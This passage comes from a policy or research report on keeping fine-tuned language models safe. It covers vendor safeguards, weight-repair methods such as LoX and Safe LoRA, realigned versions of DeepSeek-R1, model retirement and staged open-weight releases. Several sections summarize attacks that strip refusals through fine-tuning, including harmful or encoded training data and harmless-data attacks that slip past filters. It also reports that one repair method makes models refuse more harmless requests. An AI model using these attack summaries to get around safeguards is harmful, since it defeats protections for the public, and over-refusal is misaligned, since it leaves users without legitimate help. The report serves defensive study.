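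The company's safety argument for hosted tuning therefore applies only to models that stay on its servers. Its service terms let customers download certain open models and the changes they make to them, but not the company's own models without its agreement. It has since published the weights of two of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to remove safeguards from these models, or from modified versions of them, for prohibited purposes. The policy gives the company grounds for legal action but can't prevent violations.

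Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* explains how the owner of a Tinker training run can also publish a saved version of the model for other users to load. To contain a harmful model, the company would need to find any shared copies as well as suspend the original account.

It is becoming common for hosts to let customers write their own training loops. Fireworks has made its version generally available, and its current training guide includes instructions for moving to it from the older managed service. Alongside its managed jobs, Together AI advertises a service for customers who want to define their own training loop.

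### Documented practice at vendors and hosts

The table below summarizes what the companies describe in their terms and guides. A company marked "None described" may still have such a check, since companies may keep checks confidential so that attackers can't study them.

| Company | Screening of training data | Test of the tuned model | Monitoring or filtering during use | Account controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
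| OpenAI | Blocks unsafe files | 13 categories | Classifiers and abuse logs | Closed to new tuning customers |
| Microsoft | Four harm categories | Simulated conversations | Content filters | None described in its tuning guide |
| Google, for Gemini | Unspecified mitigations | Unspecified mitigations | Unspecified mitigations | Unspecified mitigations |
| Amazon | Unspecified mitigations for Claude 3 Haiku | Unspecified mitigations for Claude 3 Haiku | Moderation of Nova's responses | Approval to relax Nova's moderation |
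| Thinking Machines Lab | None described | None described | Right to monitor, but no duty | Immediate suspension |
| Together AI | Format checks only | None described | Right to monitor | Suspension over credible risk of harm |
| Fireworks AI | None described | None described | None described, with little stored data | Suspension |

The entries for Google and Claude 3 Haiku come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The institute reports that "safety mitigations are in place" for tuning Gemini on Google's Vertex AI and Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, but doesn't describe them. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock must also follow Anthropic's usage policy, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

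OpenAI and Microsoft describe technical checks that apply to every tuning job. The three hosts mainly describe rules for customers and their own right to enforce them. Thinking Machines Lab also makes customers responsible for their datasets and disclaims liability for the models they create.

This difference doesn't come from control of base-model training. Microsoft did not train GPT-4o, but it screens the tuning data and tests the tuned models. A host could adopt every safeguard that OpenAI and Microsoft document for tuning jobs, including fixed thresholds, free reruns after a failed check and approval for zero data retention. It would need classifiers, test prompts and staff to handle appeals, but not the original alignment data or a pretrained checkpoint.

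The same safeguards would protect less at a host, because a customer it turns away can tune the same open model elsewhere. The host can at least keep its filters and suspensions effective for models trained on its own service by refusing to release the tuned weights. But customers often choose open models because they want to keep and move the result, so they would be less willing to accept this restriction than a test before release.

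## Repairing and realigning inherited open weights

A host that downloads an open-weight model can change the weights in three ways, even without control of base-model training. It can give the released model new safety training (realignment), harden the model before customers tune it, and repair a customer's tuned model before serving or releasing it.

### LoX: hardening without training

Most hardening methods need a long training run, but LoX (low-rank extrapolation) needs only arithmetic on two sets of weights. For each weight matrix, the host subtracts the pretrained version from the aligned version. The difference, ΔW, is everything that alignment changed. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into simple components and ranks them by size. The host strengthens the largest ones:

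W_hardened = W_pretrained + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

Proj_k keeps the part of ΔW along its k strongest directions, and α sets how much of that part to add. The method uses the smallest k for which adding this part to the pretrained model makes it almost as safe as the aligned one. For Llama-2-7B, six directions out of thousands were enough. Setting α to 1.25 made those six 2.25 times as strong as before.

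*LoX* reports that after fine-tuning, a smaller share of the total weight change lay along the strongest alignment directions, and models whose share fell further tended to lose more safety. The method therefore strengthens these directions beforehand, which makes them harder for the customer's fine-tuning to overcome.

The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B themselves with 65,600 preference examples, then fine-tuned it with and without LoX. As an alternative to LoX, they added a few safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

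| Tuning data | Harmful answers, no defense | With LoX | With added safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX did much better than added safety data against openly harmful examples, but somewhat worse on most of the other datasets. It had little effect on performance. Math accuracy fell from 37.1% to 36.5%, and helpfulness after tuning on Dolly rose slightly.

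The results were less consistent on other models. When the researchers aligned Llama-2 with only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the rate of harmful answers under the "obedient agent" attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On a Mistral model tuned on Alpaca, LoX reduced harmful answers only from 69% to 66%, and the model produced nonsense unless α was much lower. At a high learning rate, LoX gave no benefit on the math task, so a host would still need to limit the training settings.

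A host would also be applying LoX to models that somebody else aligned. The weight difference between a released chat model and its pretrained checkpoint reflects training for instruction following, style and much else, so the strongest directions in that difference may have less to do with safety than they did in these experiments. A host that realigned a model itself could apply LoX to the difference between its copies from before and after realignment. This would avoid the problem and the need for a pretrained checkpoint, but nobody seems to have tested realignment followed by LoX.

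### Safe LoRA: projecting the customer's update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the same kind of comparison to repair a model after tuning. For each layer, they calculate an alignment matrix V and use it to build a projection P:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

P = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ

repaired update = P × customer's update

The projection keeps the part of the customer's update that lies along the directions in V and removes the rest. Safe LoRA applies it only to layers where the projected update differs greatly from the original, meaning that their cosine similarity is below a threshold.

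Suppose that a layer has only two weights. They are (1, 1) in the unaligned model and (4, 5) in the aligned model, so alignment moved them by v = (3, 4). A customer's run then changes them by u = (3, −1). The projection splits this update in two:

kept = [(u · v) / (v · v)] × v = (5 / 25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)

removed = (3, −1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8)

The similarity between the update and its kept part is about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, Safe LoRA would project this layer, and the final weights would be (4.6, 5.8) instead of (7, 4).

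The example also shows a gap in the method. An update of (−3, −4) would exactly reverse alignment and return the weights to (1, 1), but Safe LoRA would not change it because it lies along the same line as v and so has a similarity of 1. The projection removes movement perpendicular to v, whether or not it is harmful, and permits movement backward along v. A real attack is unlikely to reverse alignment exactly, but an attacker who knows the method might try to get close. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may find ways around it.

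The researchers mostly use a faster formula, VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. It took 0.0086 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact version. It also rescales the part of the update it keeps. In the two-weight case, it multiplies that part by the length of v. If alignment had barely changed a layer, the formula would shrink the customer's update almost to nothing.

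In one of the main tests, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every adapter layer. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, matching the original model's rate, and the general quality score returned almost to its original level. The repair had apparently undone most of the fine-tuning. That is a good outcome when all the training data is harmful, but it shows little about whether the method can preserve useful learning.

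Their experiments on summarizing dialogues are a better test. They projected only about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and about 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The compliance rate below is the share of harmful requests whose replies contain no standard refusal phrase. The summary score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 34.0% for Llama-2 and 28.7% for Llama-3 before any tuning.

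| Model and tuning data | Compliance, before → after repair | Summary score, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, with 100 harmful examples | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-2, summaries only | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Llama-3, with 100 harmful examples | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Llama-3, summaries only | 7.3% → 7.0% | 49.0% → 47.6% |

The repaired models kept nearly all they had learned about summarizing, and Llama-2 became much safer. For Llama-3 tuned on harmless data, the repair lowered task performance by more than a point and barely improved safety. A host could avoid that loss by testing each tuned model first and repairing only those that need it.

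If the developer hasn't published a pretrained checkpoint, a host can still use Safe LoRA by making its own unaligned copy of the model. Hsu and colleagues made one by tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples, and the repair worked about as well as with a pretrained checkpoint.

### Doubts about a separate safety direction

LoX and Safe LoRA both assume that the main changes made during alignment have a special connection to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. In one experiment, they tuned the models on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of each update that lay along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered math accuracy less.

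Ponkshe and colleagues also tried keeping only the part of the fine-tuning update along the alignment directions, as Safe LoRA does. This preserved more of the benefit of useful training, and more of the harm from harmful training, than keeping the part along random directions. They conclude that any change along the alignment directions strongly affects behavior, and that these directions are not specific to safety.

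These findings weaken the explanation for Safe LoRA more than its results, because Safe LoRA changes only some layers and it may be easier to restore refusals than to erase a skill. They still give a host good reason to measure performance on the customer's task after every repair, especially for tasks harder than summarizing.

Other repair methods use similar comparisons. *SafeMERGE* (2025) selectively merges layers of the tuned model with those of a safe one, and *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) chooses what to prune by the distance between an adapter's weights and their projection. Both depend on the same assumption about alignment directions.

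### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a repair that needs neither a pretrained checkpoint nor the customer's training data. The host first runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the original chat model. At each layer, it subtracts the average internal signal for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. The repair then adds a small change to the layer's weights W:

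ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This multiplies the component of the layer's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. If λ is 0.2, a component of 2.0 becomes 2.4. The change strengthens a signal that should help the model recognize and refuse harmful requests. Unlike Safe LoRA, it doesn't remove anything that the customer's run added.

The host can store the change as a very small adapter and attach it to any model tuned from the same base. For models with 1 to 2 billion weights, finding the directions took a minute or two on one older GPU.

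Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on models that other people had tuned and published, which makes their study more realistic than most. The table gives averages over eight Llama-3.2-1B models, including the pretrained checkpoint, and four models from each of the other families. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The third score measures willingness to answer harmless requests, and the last general knowledge and reasoning.

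| Family | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

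Safety improved in every family, but the models also refused more harmless requests. The larger models, which are closer to what a commercial host would sell, had the worst trade-off. On Qwen3.5-27B, the loss on harmless requests was greater than the gain in safety. The tests also don't cover the tasks people had tuned these models for, such as writing code or calling functions, so a host can't tell from them what a customer would lose.

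The safety scores are uncertain. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. On the smaller models, relying on a single judge could turn the average safety gain into a loss.

Part of the over-refusal seems to come from the choice of harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi replaced them with Alpaca instructions for two models that had responded badly. Both then answered more harmless requests than before the repair, although one lost about two-thirds of its safety gain. On the Llama-3.2-1B models, the older method RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points, versus 8.5 for the new adapter, but it slightly reduced over-refusal, so a host that serves many ordinary businesses might prefer it.

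### Microsoft's new training for DeepSeek-R1

Companies have also realigned a large model they did not train. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's own safety as moderate and says adding a separate risk control system improves safety. The paper also warns that further tuning a public model could compromise its protections.

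Microsoft retrained R1 and released the result as MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub (2025) added to its model catalog that April. Microsoft wanted the model to refuse more harmful requests and to answer questions on topics that R1 avoided, such as those politically sensitive in China.

The training data consisted of about 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, which Microsoft developed. R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets, so Microsoft did not need DeepSeek's alignment data. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* compares the new model with the original R1 and with R1-1776, an earlier retrained version from the search company Perplexity.

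| Test | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior in answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Previously blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| AIME 2024, competition math | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| HumanEval, programming | 86.6% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

R1-1776 shows that removing one kind of refusal doesn't by itself make a model safer in other ways. MAI-DS-R1 was less than half as likely as R1 to give a harmful answer, and its knowledge, math and programming scores hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, however, and MAI-DS-R1 still gave harmful answers to 38.5% of the cybercrime prompts, down from 51.9% for R1. It has the same architecture and knowledge cutoff as R1, and Microsoft warns that some of R1's biases may remain.

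Microsoft does not report testing whether the new safety training survives fine-tuning by a customer. The safety training probably needs separate hardening, since extra refusal training alone did not protect Llama-2.

### Other versions of R1

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecom company China Unicom describe realigning the full-size R1 and six smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from it. They updated all the weights of all seven models, using a dataset of about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning examples were meant to protect the models' abilities.

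On a Chinese safety test, average accuracy at identifying risky content rose from 73.6% to 84.4%. The refusal rate for risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and the share of harmful replies fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. (The paper's text gives a gain of 18.39 percentage points in refusals, but the rates in its table differ by 8.39.) Reasoning scores changed slightly. The largest falls were 3.1 points on a math test and 4.1 on a programming test, while one model gained 5.0 points on science questions.

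Huawei and Zhejiang University made another version of the DeepSeek model, using 1,000 of Huawei's AI chips. DeepSeek had no apparent involvement, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. Huawei said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, whereas Microsoft had trained the same weights to discuss them. Realignment therefore lets a host choose a model's rules as well as strengthen them, and customers would need to know who chose the rules.

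NVIDIA offers companies a general recipe for realigning open-weight models. The company reports raising one model's content safety score from 88% to 94% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Technical obstacles

The main technical obstacle, as with other defenses, is that customers who download the repaired model can undo the repair. This is even easier if the host supplies the Safety Direction Adapter as a separate file, because customers can detach it. Han and Takahashi also warn that reversing the adapter's sign could weaken refusals.

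Each method also needs adjusting for each model. LoX needs a suitable α, and Safe LoRA needs a threshold, which *SafeMERGE* searched for between 0.1 and 1.0. The wrong setting can make the model produce nonsense, undo the fine-tuning the customer paid for or leave the model unsafe. A host can automate the search but needs good tests of both safety and task performance.

Microsoft and China Unicom realigned inherited open weights despite missing alignment data. Safe LoRA and the Safety Direction Adapter need no safety training examples.

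### Commercial obstacles

Cost matters most for realignment. A host might retrain a 671-billion-weight model on hundreds of thousands of examples only if many customers used it. Hosts can also share the cost by publishing the retrained models, as Microsoft and China Unicom did with their versions of R1. LoX, Safe LoRA and the Safety Direction Adapter are cheap enough to apply to a host's whole catalog, and testing the results would probably cost more than applying them.

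A host can keep offering the exact published model for customers who want it and give the realigned version a new name, as Microsoft did. But an attacker would then choose the original, so the realigned version would protect the tuning service only if the host stopped offering the original for tuning.

Demand for realigned models is uncertain. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers with many hosts, reported in its listing *MAI DS R1* that no provider had served the model since December 12, 2025. By then R1 was almost a year old, so customers may have moved on to newer models.

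Licenses are another commercial obstacle, since a host needs permission to modify a model and sell the result. MAI-DS-R1 has the permissive MIT license, so another host could adopt it or train it further. Other licenses may restrict changes or require the modified model to have a different name. Modifying a model can also create legal duties.

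## Patching, retraining and retiring models after an attack

Once a researcher or customer has shown that a tuning run can break a model's safeguards, the provider can patch, retrain or retire the model. Patching changes the checks around the model, such as the filter on training files, but leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining produces a new base model that ought to resist the attack. Retiring the old model ends access to it. A provider that retrains usually has to retire the old model too, because a safer base model does little good while attackers can still tune the old one.

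### From a report to a fix

When a researcher tells a closed-model vendor that a harmless-looking training file removes its model's refusals, the vendor first repeats the attack to confirm it. It can then switch off any tuned models it knows to be harmful, because it holds their weights, and patch the filter that let the file through. To make the base model resist the attack as well, the vendor has to harden or realign the model, test it and release it as a new version. Customers then need time to move before the vendor can shut down the old version.

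The customers' own tuned models make the move harder. A tuned model consists of the old base weights plus the change that the customer's run made:

tuned model = W_old + ΔW

If the retrained base has weights W_new, the fix is the difference W_new − W_old, and the customer's model contains none of it. Adding the old adapter, ΔW, to the new base can give the wrong weights, because ΔW was trained to correct the old base. For example, suppose a weight was 2 in the old base and the customer's task needs it to be 5. The adapter adds 3. If that weight is 4 in the new base, the old adapter raises it to 7, whereas fine-tuning again would add only 1. If the new model's layers have different sizes, the old adapter won't fit at all.

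An old adapter that weakened one model's refusals may also weaken those of its successor. The customer therefore has to train again on the new base, which requires the original training file, and then test the result. Retraining at least gives the hardened base a chance to resist any harmful data in the file.

A vendor can make the transition easier for customers by blocking new tuning jobs on the old base while existing tuned models keep running. OpenAI did this with two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced the change in August 2024 and stopped new runs two months later. OpenAI gave no safety reason, but taking the same step after an attack would prevent further fine-tuning attacks on the old base without breaking any customer's product. However, any harmful model already made would keep running until the vendor found it.

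### Changes that vendors have made after reported attacks

In the few confirmed cases of a vendor changing its tuning service after a reported attack, the changes were all patches. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they carried out while testing GPT-4 with OpenAI's cooperation. They collected prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of service, had an uncensored version of Llama 2 answer them, and kept 340 harmful pairs as training data. The tuned GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test prompts, compared with 6.8% for the original, and did about as well as the original on most of the ordinary benchmarks. The researchers estimated the whole process would cost less than $245.

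OpenAI responded with mitigations, including a filter on some harmful prompts. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the attack, the filter made it harder, but their own training examples still passed.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), published a month later, reports that a filter blocked small harmful datasets for GPT-4. Ten examples of the same kind of data had been enough to make GPT-3.5 more harmful. Harmless datasets passed the GPT-4 filter and still raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. Patching the filter further wouldn't have helped much, because those datasets contained no harmful content to detect.

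Two later reports ended without a published fix. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) describes an attack that encodes harmful training data so that filters can't read it. The researchers gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice. When the paper was published, only trusted commercial partners could tune GPT-4, so ordinary customers could not use the attack. The paper doesn't say that the report led to this restriction. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes an attack that uses harmless data. The researchers first contacted OpenAI on January 17, 2025, and the company paid them a bounty five weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the vulnerability and allowed publication, but the paper doesn't mention any change to either service.

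Google's response is the best documented. After *Fun-tuning* (2025) reported that attackers could use Gemini's tuning service to develop prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model), Google restricted the service's learning rate and batch size. The attack did not remove any safety training, so Google's response is only indirect evidence of how vendors handle attacks that do.

None of these reports describes a vendor retraining or retiring a base model because of a fine-tuning attack. Vendors may have hardened later models without announcing it, since an announcement could help attackers, but the public record doesn't show that they have used their control of base-model training to respond to these attacks.

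### How long retirement takes

OpenAI's published policy gives some idea of how quickly a vendor could retire a vulnerable model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can retire a model faster if it has safety or compliance concerns, but promises to give as much notice as it reasonably can.

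If a vendor took two months to retrain a model and then gave six months' notice, attackers could fine-tune the vulnerable version for eight months. The vendor could prevent this only by blocking new fine-tuning jobs or invoking the safety exception, and either would give honest customers less time to train and test replacements.

OpenAI has sometimes given less notice than its current policy suggests. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions three months later, on January 14, 2027. It gives no reason for the shorter period. In March 2023, before the current policy, it gave three days' notice before the listed shutdown of four Codex programming models. A vendor can evidently retire a model quickly if it accepts the disruption.

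OpenAI has also changed how it treats tuned models when it retires their base models. In August 2023, it announced that models tuned through its original service would stop working the following January, and that customers would have to tune new ones on newer bases. That November, it announced the retirement of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but exempted models that customers had tuned from it. The base model was due to shut down in September 2024. OpenAI later scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for removal on October 23, 2026. A harmful model tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 could therefore have stayed in use for about three years if OpenAI's other checks had missed it.

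Under the current rule, fine-tuned models shut down when their base model does. This is worse for customers but better for security, because it removes harmful tuned models the vendor never detected. There may be exceptions, since OpenAI says some developers can arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A vendor that retired a model because of an attack would have to refuse such arrangements, or at least restrict them to customers it trusted.

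### The end of self-serve tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI is also closing the tuning service. The table combines OpenAI's schedule for the service with the retirement dates of the main models customers have tuned.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
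| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can create new self-serve jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with models tuned from them |

A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the result for about a week. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, but by then customers will have no self-serve way to tune it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it won't add new models to the service before it closes. These customers therefore can't train a new adapter on a newer OpenAI model, and will have to write better prompts for an untuned model or tune another company's model.

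To explain the closure, OpenAI told developers in an email quoted by Sawers that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". It does not present the closure as a safety measure. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer guesses that OpenAI wants to save money. Another customer, in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, asks whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini will have been wasted.

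Closing OpenAI's fine-tuning service will stop new attacks through it more reliably than any filter or hardening method, but some of the risk may move elsewhere. Sawers notes that open-weight models remain available for tuning, as do Gemini and Claude through cloud services. A customer who leaves OpenAI for a hosting provider may face fewer checks on the training data and the tuned model.

### Copies of open weights

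An open-weight developer can publish a safer version of its model, and a host can stop offering the old one, but neither can delete the copies people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues point out that a company serving a closed model can give everyone a fix at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only if users choose to adopt it.

Copies can spread quickly. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, shows 410,074 downloads in one month and lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. If Z.ai published a safer GLM-5.3, none of these copies would change, just as an old adapter doesn't gain the fixes in a new base. Someone would have to make each quantized or fine-tuned version again from the new weights.

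Other people also keep complete copies of the original weights. *Inkling*, a Hugging Face repository with no connection to Thinking Machines, mirrors the company's model of the same name under its Apache 2.0 license. Taking down the official copy would not affect the mirror.

Companies have occasionally withdrawn open-weight models. Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, off Hugging Face in 2024. In 2025, Google removed its Gemma models from AI Studio, a website for trying out models. Neither withdrawal followed a tuning attack, and copies of the models remained available. Withdrawing a model can still reduce casual use, particularly if the large hosts take part, but a determined attacker can use any remaining copy.

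Retiring a model therefore cuts off its users only if the model is closed. OpenAI plans to withdraw o3, a closed model, from general service on December 11, 2026. The company used o3 as the baseline when it decided in 2025 that gpt-oss, an open model, was safe to publish. Anyone who has the gpt-oss weights can keep using and tuning them indefinitely.

### OpenAI's worst-case tuning test

Developers can't recall open weights, so they have to look for dangerous uses of fine-tuning before release. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

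They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. The work had three parts:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities.
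2. For biology, they trained it to answer questions while using a web browser. The data included public biology tests, material from specialists, and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles of the kind used in competitions, with access to a command line and a browser.

On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the biology-tuned gpt-oss scored above the approximate expert score of 20%, while the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. The tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it on that task. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 that did not refuse on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that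 studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

The hacking training raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where models had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which a short course of hacking puzzles did not correct.

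OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, called High capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tuned versions and concluded that they did not reach this threshold in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. It published the original weights but kept the tuned versions private.

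OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same cuts, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology. Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, but that team tried to remove nearly all the relevant text, and a model can probably learn most of a subject from half the documents.

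### What such a test can miss

A fine-tuning test shows only how far the testers got, and someone else may get further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try further pretraining the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add. It uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public. *GLM-5.3* says that the model's hacking ability developed faster than Z.ai had expected.

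| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench, developing working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had a starting point for a much more capable hacking model, if they could match Z.ai's training. Few attackers could, but a test based on 264 puzzles would probably have missed this potential. The gpt-oss results have the same problem, since they also come from 2025, when the strongest models were much worse at hacking than they are now.

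Comparing new models only with those already available can also let risk build up across releases. If developers accept any model that is no more than three points better than the best public one, ten releases in a row could add 30 points without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so by using its High threshold, but a threshold helps only if tests can detect when a model has crossed it.

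### The test of Inkling

Thinking Machines ran a similar but simpler test before publishing Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. It reasoned that refusals can't be a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model, so it tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tuned versions offered no new help and remained comparable to other open-weight models.

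As described, this test measures what Inkling can already do without its refusals, but not what an attacker could add by training the model in biology or hacking, which was the more ambitious part of OpenAI's test. The difference may be modest in biology, where most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding a browser. It could be larger in hacking, given the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

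Outsiders can't judge the result closely because Thinking Machines gives no scores for the tuned versions. It did have four other organizations test the model before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that Inkling adds no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also reports that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play, and recommends that companies using the model add their own filters.

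A host could run either kind of test on a model it has downloaded and leave the model out of its catalog if the results were bad. But only the developer can run the test early enough to keep the weights from spreading.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay losing control of a model. While the developer is the only one serving the model, it can patch the service, retrain the model or withdraw it, as a closed-model vendor can.

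In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai planned to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, say that Z.ai then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

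The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and many organizations take longer than that to install a fix. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* gave OpenAI more than six times as long to deal with a single attack on its own service.

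It is also hard to tell whether the delay made the model itself safer. The GLM-5.3 page lists many capability scores, including for hacking, but no results from safety evaluations. If Z.ai strengthened the model's refusals, a short tuning run could probably remove them. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

Thinking Machines proposes more stages, starting with access for a small group, followed by monitored public access and then open weights. Each step would depend on evidence from the one before, and a developer could stop at any of them. A stage in which the developer hosts fine-tuning would be especially informative, because the developer could see what customers and attackers do with the model and still respond. The company plans to publish more detailed criteria, but has not yet said what evidence should justify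 moving to the next stage or what should stop a release.

The stages help only if a bad result can delay or prevent the release. Commercial pressure discourages both, since a rival may publish a similar model in the meantime. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release when a model crosses red lines, such as thresholds for help with biological threats. They say that if a developer discovers the problem only after publishing the weights, the response has to come from the companies that distribute, host and use the model.

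## Dividing responsibility between open-weight developers and hosts

Suppose a customer pays a host to tune an open-weight model on a file that teaches it to obey every request. The customer downloads the tuned model, uses it to write messages that seem to come from banks, and steals people's savings. The customer is clearly guilty of fraud, but it is harder to decide whether the host or the model's developer should also be held responsible, because each could have done something to prevent the crime and neither intended it.

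### Four grounds for responsibility

There are four common reasons to hold someone responsible for a harm: they could have prevented it, they knew about it, they caused it, or they profited from it.

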